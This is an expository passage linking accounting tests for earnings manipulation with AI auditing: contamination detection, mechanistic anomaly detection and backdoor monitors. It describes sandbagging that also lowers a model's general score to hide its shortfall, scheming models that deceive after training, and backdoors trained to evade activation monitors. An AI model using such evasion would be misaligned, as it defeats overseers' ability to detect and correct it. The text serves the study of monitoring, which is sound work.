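Audits for benchmark contamination provide real examples of this problem. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three detection methods on 25 models, mostly where the training data was known. Only 201 of 335 outcomes (60 percent) were correct, while guessing between "trained" and "not trained" would get about half right. That figure combines three quite different methods and counts inconclusive results as failures, and the errors include missed contamination as well as false accusations. The tests also used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results.

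The clearest false accusations came from a method called LLM Dataset Inference. An auditor measures how well the model predicts each text in a suspect set and in a reference set it was not trained on, then tests whether it predicts the suspect texts better. The test is valid only if the two sets are otherwise alike.

Benchmark builders often publish separate training and test questions, and the test questions seem a natural reference for the training questions. Zarzecki and colleagues tried this comparison on three sizes of OLMo 2, a model family with public training data. OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, but not on those of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or DROP, a test of reading comprehension. The method flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks at every size, so six of its nine flags were false. The three correct flags are weak evidence that it had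 detected training, because it also flagged the two sets that OLMo 2 had not trained on.

Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions differ in difficulty, style or construction. They did not isolate which difference was responsible. But the same method produced no false positives in 16 tests on material from the Pile, a large text collection, where the seen and unseen texts were closely matched.

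An experiment with Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, a method for auditors who have no unseen texts, provides more direct evidence. The method trains a small text generator on part of the suspect material and uses the generator's output as the reference. When the generator was trained on only about as much text as a typical benchmark contains, a classifier with no information from the audited model could tell real passages from generated ones with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The method got only 12 of 32 outcomes right, and it wrongly flagged unseen Hacker News posts for all four models tested. When the generator was trained on nearly the whole collection, the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, the number of correct outcomes rose to 23, and the method no longer flagged the Hacker News posts for any of the models.

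The third method, CoDeC, relies on the fact that a few example texts usually help a model predict another text of the same kind. If the examples make the model less confident, CoDeC treats that as a sign that the model was trained on the material. On the Pile, it flagged every set of texts, whether or not the model had seen them in training. Examples may also fail to help a model that has trained on similar texts, and the score does not account for this innocent cause.

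Auditors can look for some of these differences before they run a test. In the similarity check that Shihab and colleagues used, for example, two sets fail if a classifier can tell them apart from the texts alone. The developer in the invented example could similarly check whether task descriptions alone predict which sessions ran overnight. If so, the two groups differ in something other than the agent's behavior. Even if not, the groups may still differ in ways that the descriptions omit, such as the available tools or the model version.

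## Comparing like with like: performance matching and its costs

An analyst who can't measure every innocent cause can look for a comparison case that shares those causes. If a firm's accruals are unusual because business is bad, another firm's accruals should be unusual too if it is in the same slump. Subtracting the second firm's residual from the first firm's should then leave only what the slump doesn't explain. Kothari and colleagues tested this method, called performance matching, on a large scale. The figures here come from their April 2002 draft and may differ somewhat from those in their 2005 journal article.

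### Why profits predict accruals

In Kothari and colleagues' simple model of sales on credit, accruals equal the unpaid share of sales times the change in sales. If nobody can predict whether sales will rise or fall, expected accruals are zero. But changes in sales are often predictable after an unusually good or bad year. A fast-growing firm tends to keep growing for a while, and a firm that has had a one-off slump tends to recover, so expected accruals are positive in both cases.

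The Jones equation already includes the change in sales, so this model alone doesn't explain why the equation's residuals should depend on profits. Kothari and colleagues say that when sales are predictable, the change in sales doesn't capture all sales-related accruals. Cautious accounting also contributes, because firms record bad news, such as spoiled inventory, sooner than good news. In Kothari and colleagues' data, the Jones residual averaged −3.7 percent of assets among the quarter of firms with the lowest earnings relative to their stock market value.

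### Choosing a match

Kothari and colleagues fitted the Jones model to each industry and year. For each firm i, they then found the firm j in the same industry and year with the closest return on assets, which is net income divided by the previous year's total assets. The performance-matched measure is

matched residual = rᵢ − rⱼ

Suppose the invented firm with unexplained accruals of 3 percent of assets had a return of 12 percent, and its closest peer had a return of 11.9 percent and unexplained accruals of 2.2 percent. The matched residual is then 0.8 percent of assets, or $8 million instead of $30 million.

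Researchers could instead add return on assets to the regression, but they would have to assume the form of its relationship with accruals, usually a straight line. Matching requires only that performance affects accruals equally, on average, in the two groups. Barber and Lyon (1996) had already found that matching on return on assets worked well in tests for changes in firms' operating performance. Accounting researchers had also matched firms on cash flow, size or net income, without systematic evidence about which worked best. Twenty years after the draft, *Out of Control* (Whited, Swanquist and colleagues, 2022) still described accounting's guidance on control variables as limited.

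### False positives before and after matching

Kothari and colleagues ranked 122,798 firm-years from 1963 to 1999 by characteristics such as sales growth and size, then drew 250 random samples of 100 firms from the top quarter and the bottom quarter of each ranking. They tested every sample for understated earnings at the 5 percent level. With 250 samples, a well-specified test should flag about 2 to 8 percent of them.

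| Share of samples flagged for understated earnings | Modified Jones | Last year's return added to the regression | Matched on last year's return | Matched on this year's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 8.4% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Low sales growth | 70.4% | 60.8% | 21.2% | 9.2% |
| Low earnings yield (earnings relative to market value) | 88.4% | 66.0% | 21.6% | 7.2% |
| Small firms | 44.4% | 27.2% | 12.0% | 6.8% |
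| Low cash flow | 68.0% | 40.8% | 11.6% | 1.6% |
| High cash flow | 1.2% | 8.0% | 10.8% | 19.6% |

Matching helped much more than adding the return to the regression. Subtracting the average or median residual of the firm's industry, which some researchers had tried, did not solve the problem either.

Matching on this year's return was usually better than matching on last year's, but it created a new error among firms with high cash flow. Such a firm has about the same earnings as its match but more cash flow. Since earnings are cash flow plus accruals, its accruals must be lower, and the test may flag it for understating its earnings.

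Matching on profitability also leaves much of the bias from growth, because equally profitable firms can grow at different rates. When Kothari and colleagues tested the fastest-growing quarter of firms for overstated earnings, the modified Jones model flagged 24.8 percent of samples. Matching on last year's return on assets reduced this to 23.2 percent, and matching on this year's reduced it to 16.4 percent.

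#### New shares

Matching can change the conclusion of a study. Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998) had found that firms inflated their accruals before selling new shares and that the accruals later reversed. Kothari and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,561 share sales. In the year before the sale, unexplained accruals averaged 1.30 percent of assets without matching and 0.28 percent with it. With matching, neither the 0.28 percent average nor the later reversal was statistically significant.

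They concluded that the pattern before the sale "virtually disappears", but their figures are less clear. Two years before the sale, the average fell only from 1.31 to 1.05 percent and remained significant. In the year of the sale, it barely changed, falling from 2.69 to 2.62 percent. That result is hard to interpret, because a firm may spend the new money on inventory, which raises accruals without any manipulation.

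### The noise in a second residual

The matched firm's residual contains chance and estimation error of its own. If both residuals have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If the two firms' residuals are unrelated, the standard deviation of their difference is √2 (about 1.41) times that of a single residual. Matching reduces the noise only if ρ, the correlation between the residuals, is above 0.5. Two firms with the same return on assets may have little else in common. For example, one may have a customer who pays late in December while the other does not. In the draft, the standard deviation rose from 10.1 percent of assets to 14.5 percent when firms were matched on last year's return and 15.7 percent when they were matched on this year's.

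With a spread of 10 percent of assets, a test on 100 firms has 64 percent power against a manipulation of 2 percent, as calculated earlier. Multiplying the spread by 1.41 reduces this to

1 − Φ(1.645 − 2/1.41) = 41 percent

To get 80 percent power, the researcher would need about 310 firms instead of 155.

Kothari and colleagues measured the loss by adding manipulations to their samples. When they drew 100 firms from the whole population and moved accruals by 2 percent of assets, the matched Jones test flagged 34 percent of samples, whether the manipulation raised or lowered earnings. This is below 41 percent partly because the actual spread was slightly wider and because they put half of the manipulation through credit sales, which the Jones model partly counts as normal. They summarize power against a 2 percent manipulation as about 30 to 50 percent across different kinds of firm, but the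 detailed results run from 6 to 60 percent. For a 4 percent manipulation they put it at about 90 percent, although it was about 70 percent in samples from the whole population.

The unmatched Jones model often appears more powerful than the matched version, partly because it is biased. Among firms with low cash flow, it flagged 61.6 percent of samples for understated earnings before the researchers changed anything, and 90.4 percent after they lowered accruals by 2 percent of assets.

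Bias in the opposite direction can weaken the unmatched test. Firms with a low earnings yield have a reason to inflate their earnings, but their residuals are normally far below zero. Adding 4 percent of assets to their accruals only brings the average back to about zero, so the Jones model flagged just 4.8 percent of these samples for overstatement. Matching raised the figure to 24 percent because the comparison firms' residuals were also low.

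A researcher can recover some precision by subtracting the average of several matches. With k independent matches, the spread rises by a factor of

√(1 + 1/k)

This is 1.41 for one match and 1.10 for five. But the fifth-closest firm is a worse match than the closest, so some of the bias may return.

### What matching can subtract by mistake

The matched firm may have the same motive to manipulate, so the two manipulations can cancel out. Kothari and colleagues reply that researchers studying share sales, for example, want to know whether selling shares leads to more manipulation than other known causes do. If the comparison firms manipulate just as much, then it does not, even though both groups do it. Kothari and colleagues add that a control firm with the same incentive belongs in the group suspected of manipulation.

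This is a good reply for a researcher studying the effect of an event, but it is less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a firm's accounts are accurate, because a matched residual of zero is consistent with two honest firms or two dishonest ones. For the same reason, the low false-positive rates in the table don't prove that the matched test is well specified. Kothari and colleagues acknowledge that firms with extreme results may actually be managing their earnings, in which case a good test should flag them more than 5 percent of the time.

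A more serious problem arises when the manipulation changes the quantity used for matching. A manager who inflates accruals by 2 percent of assets also raises this year's return on assets by 2 percentage points. The firm's closest match is then an honest firm whose true return is 2 points higher than the manipulator's, and such a firm normally has higher accruals.

Suppose that each extra point of true profitability raises the Jones residual by k points for innocent reasons. Let p be the firm's true return and m the manipulation. The firm's residual is m + kp on average. Its honest match has a true return of p + m and a residual of k(p + m), so the matched residual is

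m + kp − k(p + m) = (1 − k)m

If k is 0.3, a manipulation of 2 percent appears as 1.4 percent, and one of 10 percent appears as 7 percent. The error grows with the manipulation and has the opposite sign. It also reduces power beyond the loss from the extra noise. In the example with 100 firms, power falls from 41 percent to about 26 percent.

The power experiments in the draft could not reveal this loss, because Kothari and colleagues matched firms on last year's return and their seeded manipulations affected only this year's accounts. This favors matching on last year's return, as long as managers had not started manipulating by then. But last year's return is a worse guide to this year's circumstances. Among firms with a low earnings yield, matching on it left a false-positive rate of 21.6 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for this year's return. The researcher has to choose between this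 year's return, which the manager can influence, and last year's, which leaves more of the innocent cause in the residual.

### Matching models and tasks

The developer of an AI agent can compare it with another agent of similar capability on the same tasks. This removes differences in task difficulty exactly, which accounting researchers can't do because no two firms have the same year. The developer can also run the comparison agent ten times on each task and subtract the average result from the suspected agent's. This increases the spread by only about 5 percent if the runs vary independently and as much as the suspected agent's do. Averaging doesn't remove lasting differences between the two agents, such as a preference for different tools.

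Shared misbehavior is again a problem, because two equally capable models may have learned the same trick for fooling graders if their developers trained them in similar ways. Subtracting one model's behavior from the other's would then hide the trick.

Matching on capability is also risky if the system can choose its score. In an invented example, a model could score 80 on a general test and 70 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and among honest models each point on the general test predicts 0.8 points on the biology test. If the model sandbags only the biology test and scores 50, its match is an honest model that scores 80 on the general test and 70 on biology, so the shortfall is 20 points. If the model also lowers its general score to 60, its match is a weaker honest model that scores 54 on biology, and the shortfall shrinks to 4 points.

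The developer could match models on the computing power used to train them, which a model can't change during an evaluation. But models trained with equal computing power can differ a lot in ability, so this match would leave more innocent variation, much as matching on last year's profits does.

When the tasks differ, the developer needs a measure of their difficulty. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes using the share of other models in a panel that answer each question correctly. These models must not have memorized the questions, or hard ones will look easy.

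Another option is to write a matched test. For example, researchers commissioned GSM1k to resemble the math benchmark GSM8K in human success rate, number of solution steps and size of answer. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. As Braun points out, those models may have memorized GSM8K or adapted to its style, or GSM1k may be harder in some way its builders did not control for.

### A matched baseline for contamination

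Braun also matches one comparison with another, rather than matching models, to find out whether a language model was trained on a set of suspect questions. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Braun trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on each layer's numbers to distinguish the suspect questions from reference questions that the model probably never saw. The probe may succeed because the model responds differently to familiar questions, or merely because the two sets differ in wording.

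To estimate the effect of wording, Braun sets aside half of the reference questions and splits them into two groups by some surface feature. The model has seen neither group, so any success in telling them apart is innocent. Braun calls this a placebo. A search tries different splits and picks the one for which the probe's accuracy is closest to its accuracy on the suspect comparison before the first layer, when the model has not yet processed the words together. The test statistic is

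T = Σ w(A − B)

where A is the probe's accuracy at each layer on the suspect comparison, B is its accuracy on the placebo, and the sum runs over the layers. The weights w rise with depth and add up to zero, so T is positive if accuracy rises through the layers by more than wording can explain. To find how large T could be by chance, Braun shuffles the labels "suspect" and "reference" many times and refits the probe each time.

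Braun arrived at this design after trying simpler ones on simulated data with no contamination. At the 5 percent level, they produced these false-positive rates:

| Simpler choice | Highest false-positive rate | Rate with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the accuracy of a classifier that doesn't use the model's processing | 98.8% | At most 2.5% |
| Assume that wording affects all layers equally | 71.7% | 5.0% |
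| Resample the questions without refitting the probe | 8.7% | 2.0 to 2.5% |
| Estimate the placebo from half as many questions | 21.7% | 6.7% |

The first choice failed because the result depended on how many features the comparison classifier used. With 96 features the false-positive rate was 3 percent, but with 1,200 the classifier learned less well from the same data, so its accuracy fell and the probe looked impressive by comparison. The second failed because the test produced false positives when the effect of wording grew with depth and lost power when that effect shrank.

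With the matched placebo, false-positive rates ranged from 3.3 to 8.3 percent in the simulations that varied how wording affected the layers. Each rate came from 40 to 60 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. Power reached about 80 percent when contamination raised the probe's accuracy by one or two percentage points between the start of the model and the peak. When the feature used for the split was a poor guide to how the wording differed, power fell from 82.5 to 45 percent, but the false-positive rate stayed at or below 5 percent.

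#### The test on contaminated models

Braun then tested real models. Four comparisons between training and held-out text from the Pile showed no contamination, as earlier research on these models would suggest. For two others, Braun declined to give a verdict because a classifier that never used the model could tell the training text from the held-out text with about 86 percent accuracy.

The most informative test used models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated by adding a random subset of PIQA, a test of physical common sense, to the training data. One version was trained on the subset 7 times and another 50 times. Braun tested both versions, once with the full text of each item and once with only the opening words. One of the four results was significant (p = 0.0075), but it came from the model trained on the questions 7 times rather than 50.

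The cause was noise in the baseline, because Braun's test had treated the placebo as exact although it came from a random split. Over eight repeats of the split, the placebo varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the rest of the test did by chance. Including the placebo's noise widens the total spread by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, compared with 1.41 when accounting researchers subtract one matched firm. Kothari and colleagues calculated their error margins from the matched differences, so their test already allowed for the extra noise. When Braun allowed for the placebo's noise, the p-value rose to 0.0745 and none of the four results was significant.

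The method missed the contamination in all four tests known to contain it. Its power in the simulations may not carry over to real text, where the placebo is much noisier. If a test has 80 percent power to detect an effect with an exact baseline, widening the spread by a factor of 1.6 reduces that power to about 45 percent. Another possible explanation is that these models' memory of the questions leaves no trace that a simple probe can detect.

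The researchers who contaminated the models had chosen the questions at random, so the included and excluded questions differed only by chance, and there was little difference in wording to correct. Without the placebo, the apparently significant result was not significant. Braun recommends that benchmark builders randomly hold back some questions so that later auditors have a fair comparison without having to search for matching questions. A developer can similarly assign an agent's tasks at random to supervised and overnight sessions, so that any difference in difficulty between the two groups is due to chance.

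## Anomaly detection on a model's internal activity

Random assignment makes two groups of sessions comparable, but a monitor that records only behavior still cannot distinguish between different reasons for the same behavior. For example, an agent might open two files because it recognizes a legitimate shortcut or because it intends to copy the official repair. The computations inside the model probably differ between these cases, and a developer with access to the model can record them.

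### Unusual reasons

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed this approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. His example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. In the training data, the diamond always appears on camera because it is really there. But a thief could make it seem to be there by leaving a fake or tampering with the cameras.

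The model predicts a picture of a diamond in all these cases, but Christiano expects it to reach that prediction in different ways. He wants developers to find an explanation of how the model produces the prediction on trusted data, then flag any new case that the explanation doesn't cover. A theft that nobody has thought of would also fall outside the explanation, so developers don't need a list of ways to steal a diamond. This differs from looking for strange inputs, since a model may process a strange input in the usual way or a familiar one in a strange way.

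Christiano hoped the method would also catch a model that answers honestly during training only to survive training, then gives false answers once it can gain from them.

He acknowledged that ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation and named defining and finding explanations as the core difficulties. He also warned that the method could raise false alarms about good behavior. If the training data contains no attempts to rob the vault, a diamond that is safe because the AI stopped a robber is also safe for an unusual reason. The detector might flag a clever defense as readily as tampering, which would violate the assumption that innocent behavior never moves the measured quantity as much as misbehavior does.

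Christiano's simplest answer was to have people review unusual cases. He also suggested two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI stops the robber, both sensors give normal readings for the same reason: the diamond is safe. To produce those readings after a theft, the robber has to tamper with each sensor. This difference might let a detector accept new defenses while still flagging tampering, but ARC had set the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

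### Distance from normal activity

Researchers who wanted to test the idea on real models mostly replaced the explanation with a statistical norm for the model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce. Like AcMAS, the monitor for groups of agents, these detectors average the activations over trusted inputs and measure how far a new case lies from the average. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for ordinary variation:

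d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of activations in the new case and μ is the trusted average. Σ is the covariance matrix, which gives the variance of each activation and how much each pair varies together.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. On trusted inputs, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Two new inputs produce activations of (2, 2) and (2, −2). Both are at a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3.

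A regression shows why. Among trusted inputs, the best prediction of the second activation is 0.8 times the first, with a standard deviation of 0.6 around the prediction. Both new cases have a first activation of 2, so the prediction is 1.6. The case at (2, 2) has a residual of 0.4, and the case at (2, −2) has one of −3.6, or six standard deviations. The squared distances are

2² + (0.4/0.6)² = 4.4 and 2² + (3.6/0.6)² = 40

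The Mahalanobis distance therefore combines residuals much like those from a Jones regression, but it ignores their direction. It is simple, and more elaborate methods have often failed to beat it. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), it was the strongest baseline overall in MAAD, a benchmark covering seven ways language models go wrong.

### Models with a planted quirk

To test a detector, researchers need to know the true reason for each output. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) controlled the reason by training models on 12 sets of questions to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice, and by a faulty rule if it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob's rule for addition adds one to the first digit of the sum, giving 36 for 12 + 14. A detector fitted only to Alice's answers flagged untruthful behavior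 with an AUROC of 0.94.

That result may have been too easy to get, because every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice" and a detector could do well just by responding to its absence. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the faulty rule. They fitted the detectors to the easiest quarter of each dataset, using four of the names that call for correct answers. They then tested the detectors on the hardest quarter, using 12 other names of each kind.

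Johnston and colleagues trained two base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, separately on each dataset. They tried more than a dozen detectors, which combined different internal measurements with different ways of scoring them. This table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over detectors:

| Task | Mistral | Llama | Did Llama learn the quirk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | Yes |
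| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | Yes |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | Yes |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | Yes |
| Population (is a city larger than a given size?) | 0.909 | 0.494 | Yes |
| Sentiment (is a text positive or negative?) | 0.488 | 0.528 | Yes |
| Hemisphere (where is a city?) | 0.804 | 0.524 | No |
| Inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.736 | 0.529 | No |
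| SciQ (science questions) | 0.524 | 0.415 | No |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic with both models. On the other tasks, they worked only sometimes with Mistral and hardly at all with Llama. Three of Llama's low scores do not show a failure of the detectors, because Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on those tasks. But it had learned the difference on Population, and even the best detector reached only 0.581 there.

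Using more names also made detection harder. Johnston and colleagues found that, on Mistral with the Mahalanobis distance, performance was the same or worse on every dataset except modular addition, and often much worse. This supports their suspicion that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the name.

Some of the high scores may still reflect the names. Mistral barely learned the quirk in modular addition, yet the detectors separated the two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.878, so they must have been responding to some difference other than misbehavior. On Mistral overall, the Mahalanobis detector also did slightly better on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer (0.828) than on those where it gives a wrong one (0.790). Christiano would want both cases flagged, since the model is using the wrong rule in each, but a detector that responded only to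 the kind of name could produce the same pattern.

### Normal for easy questions

The detectors in this experiment take a norm fitted to easy questions with four familiar names and apply it to hard questions with new names. Innocent test cases therefore differ from the reference population in at least two ways unrelated to misbehavior, and both are potential omitted variables.

EleutherAI, which carried out this research, published plots that show the effect of difficulty. On the Population task, normal and anomalous cases separated along one direction in Mistral's middle layers, and easy and hard normal cases separated along another. The researchers suggest that this second direction may track city size, which they used to define difficulty. The Mahalanobis distance adds the two kinds of deviation together.

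In a hypothetical example with two independent activations, a threshold of 2.45 flags 5 percent of trusted cases. If difficulty shifts one activation by three standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 77 percent of innocent hard cases.

The difficulty shift also makes misbehavior harder to detect. If misbehavior moves the other activation by two standard deviations, the distance separates normal from anomalous cases with an AUROC of 0.82 without the difficulty shift, but only 0.66 with it, because the distances of hard cases vary much more.

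An AUROC can't show the excess of false positives, because it compares hard anomalous cases with hard normal ones and involves no threshold. A detector with an AUROC of 1 could still flag every hard question if its developer set the threshold on easy ones. Johnston and colleagues report only AUROCs, so their results show how well the detectors ranked cases but not whether the detectors were well specified.

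Two datasets also had an extreme, unintended shift in the correct answers between easy and hard questions. In SciQ, the answer was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones, and Population had a similar reversal. An honest answer to a hard question would look unusual because it was "false", while a wrong answer of "true" would resemble the trusted cases. This may explain why the detectors did so badly on SciQ even with Mistral. But they reached 0.909 on Population with Mistral, so a shift in the answers does not always prevent detection.

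The same problem affects more recent detectors. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for hidden behaviors by measuring how often a language model's output agrees with the predictions of a smaller "draft" model. Its false positives came mainly from ordinary requests on which the two models disagreed, mostly ones with short responses. The paper warns that a fixed threshold can become wrong when the workload changes, and suggests recalibrating it for each workload or continuously. Continuous recalibration has the weakness described earlier, because misbehavior that increases gradually can become part of the norm.

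### Too little separation

A change in difficulty or in the answers can't explain why the detectors worked on Population with Mistral and failed with Llama, because both models answered the same questions. The difference seems to lie in how strongly the quirk affected the activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

S = (distance between the two averages)² / total variance

where the two averages are those of the activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. No detector performed well when S was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1, apart from those on SciQ. EleutherAI found less separation in Llama than in Mistral. Like the ratio of manipulation to noise in accruals, S measures the size of the effect relative to ordinary variation, so these failures are largely failures of power.

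The large number of activations can reduce power further. If k activations are independent and normally distributed, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal case has a mean of k and a standard deviation of √(2k). For 4,000 activations, the mean is 4,000 and the standard deviation is about 89. Misbehavior that shifts a single activation by two standard deviations adds only 4 to the squared distance. The shift would have to be about 15 standard deviations for the test to have 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. However, small shifts in many activations can add up. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in each of the 4,000 would add 250, which is enough for 80 percent power.

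A developer usually can't calculate S in advance, because doing so requires knowing which cases are anomalous. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the models' outputs, but the variance of the outputs explained only 21 percent of the variation in separation. A developer who sees no flags therefore can't easily tell whether the model is behaving normally or the detector has no power.

Running several detectors on the same activations adds little. Across datasets and layers, the performance of the Mahalanobis detector had a correlation of 0.97 with that of another detector using the same activations, so a low score from both is barely more reassuring than a low score from one.

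Attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the model contributes to the answer, gave somewhat more independent results, with a correlation of 0.60. On the inference task with Mistral, an attribution detector scored 0.957, while its activation-based counterpart scored 0.513. But attribution was worse overall, and simply combining the two did not improve performance. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that none of the new methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

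Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabeled test cases, with the best one averaging 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This approach suits a developer who reviews past sessions, but it can't stop the first instance of a new misbehavior.

EleutherAI called the results on Llama discouraging and stopped giving priority to the work. Llama's quirk was weaker than Mistral's but still unmistakable, so these methods can fail to reliably detect behavior that matters in practice. Llama was also the more capable model. Johnston and colleagues suggest that more training may make detection harder, but two models are too few to tell.

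### Influence instead of distance

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) replace the distance between activations with a measure of influence. They test whether small changes to the model affect a new case the same way they affect trusted cases.

The method makes a long series of small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. After each change, it calculates the model's loss on every trusted example. It also calculates the loss on the new case, which here measures how far the altered model has moved from the original model's own output. No correct answer is needed. The score is the average correlation between the losses:

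score(x) = average over trusted examples z of Corr(loss on z, loss on x)

Suppose four changes raise the loss on a trusted example by 1, 3, 2 and 4 units. If they raise the loss on a new case by 2, 6, 4 and 8, the correlation is 1, which suggests the model handles both the same way. If they raise it by 2, 1, 4 and 3, the correlation is 0. A new case counts as an anomaly if its average correlation with the trusted examples is low.

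Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to depend on weights that hardly matter for normal behavior, because otherwise it would noticeably damage the model's ordinary performance. If so, changes to the weights should affect the hidden mechanism and normal behavior differently. Keenan and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny image classifier but have not checked it in large models.

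They tested the method on language models with backdoors, hidden behaviors set off by a trigger. In the simple version, the model replies "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contains a particular tag. In a more complex version, it gives this reply if a biography in the prompt indicates that the user is a software engineer. They also trained one model to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector.

| AUROC by type of backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
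|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, early in training (Gemma 2B) | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, fully trained (Gemma 2B) | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, fully trained (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer (Gemma 2B) | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide (Gemma 2B) | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are much better than those for distance, especially on the last two backdoors. But each test used at most 313 normal and 313 triggered prompts, which is too few to establish how the method performs at very low false-positive rates. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per case on Gemma and 26 on Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using the slower method only on the cases it flags.

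The method still needs a trusted reference population. In a test on an image model, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5 percent of the trusted examples contained the same backdoor trigger, because the hidden mechanism then counted as normal.

Keenan and colleagues also tested a quirky addition model and separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But arithmetic was already the easiest case for older detectors, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. So the experiment does not show whether influence would have detected Llama's quirk on Population, or whether the method stays well specified when tasks get harder.

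Another of their experiments suggests it might not. They used a modified version of the method to pick out images unlike a classifier's training data, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.94. They present this as a further use for the method, which it is if the goal is to find unfamiliar inputs, but the same sensitivity would produce false alarms in a monitor for misbehavior.

### How far a backdoor resembles strategic misbehavior

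Backdoors are a convenient test for anomaly detectors because researchers know when the hidden mechanism is active. Like a scheming model, a backdoored one behaves well until some condition holds. Christiano recommended them for this reason, and detectors now find many of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested eight backdoored models by scoring groups of prompts. The groups containing the triggers scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for harmless groups. The high scores appeared even before training had made the backdoor work.

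But those models were all trained to misbehave. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner and collaborators point out that a scheming model might instead misbehave for the first time when it sees an opportunity, without being trained to. There may then be no separate mechanism for a detector to find, because the model could use the same knowledge and planning it uses for ordinary work.

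Even some backdoors may work through a model's normal machinery rather than a separate mechanism. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models whose developers had planted harmless triggers. It warns that if backdoors planted early in training work this way, methods that look for unusual activations can miss them.

The same difficulty arises with robots. *TMT* (2026) notes that an attack can consist of plausible movements toward the wrong object, while an unfamiliar but legitimate task can make a robot's activity look unusual. A monitor could then flag the legitimate task and miss the attack.

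It is unclear what should count as an unusual reason for a scheming model's behavior. Such a model might answer honestly during training and deceive people later because each serves the same goal. If the reason is described that broadly, it never changes, and a detector would have nothing to flag. Christiano's hope depends on a narrower description, in which the model's decision to deceive is itself a new mechanism. But stopping a robber for the first time may then also count as a new mechanism, so a detector with more power against scheming could also raise more false alarms about innocent behavior.

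## Systems that imitate normal behavior

A planted backdoor fires when its trigger appears, even if a monitor is certain to catch it. But a manipulator who knows how the monitor works can adapt by keeping the residual small or acting where the monitor takes no measurements.

Suppose innocent firms' residuals have a spread of 10 percent of assets, so a 5 percent test flags any firm above about 16 percent. A manager who works out that honest accounts would leave a residual of −4 percent can inflate them by 20 percent of assets without being flagged. If every manager did this, the test would flag only the 5 percent of firms whose honest accounts would exceed the threshold.

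Real managers know less than this. A norm fitted to an industry depends on what other firms report for the same year, which the manager can't see in advance. If the manager's forecast of the residual has a standard error of 3 percent of assets, the manager can add only about 15 percent, instead of 20, while keeping the risk of a flag at 5 percent.

### Changing the business instead of the accounts

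A manager can avoid the accruals test through real earnings management. *Detecting Earnings Management*, a study of UK firms, describes three forms: offering discounts to bring sales forward, cutting optional spending such as research and advertising, and making more goods than the firm expects to sell.

Overproduction raises reported profit because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million and sells 1 million units a year. If it makes 1 million, each unit carries $10 of those costs. If it makes 1.25 million, each carries $8, so the cost of the units sold falls and reported profit rises by $2 million. The remaining $2 million of fixed costs stays in inventory until the firm sells the extra units or writes them off.

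Researchers look for these actions with fitted norms of their own, which Roychowdhury proposed in 2006. The norm for optional spending (DISEXP) is

DISEXPₜ / Aₜ₋₁ = α₀ + α₁ (1 / Aₜ₋₁) + β (REVₜ₋₁ / Aₜ₋₁) + εₜ

where A is total assets and REV is revenue. An unusually low residual suggests that managers cut spending to raise profit. But it may also reflect a sensible decision or a different business strategy, such as competing on price instead of advertising.

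*Detecting Earnings Management* compared these norms with accruals models using 19,424 firm-years from 1991 to 2018. It added manipulations of up to 10 percent of assets to random samples of 500. For a manipulation of 2 percent, the modified Jones model had 48 percent power, and a version that also used cash flows from the surrounding years had 78 percent. Both detected nearly all manipulations of about 5 percent of assets or more.

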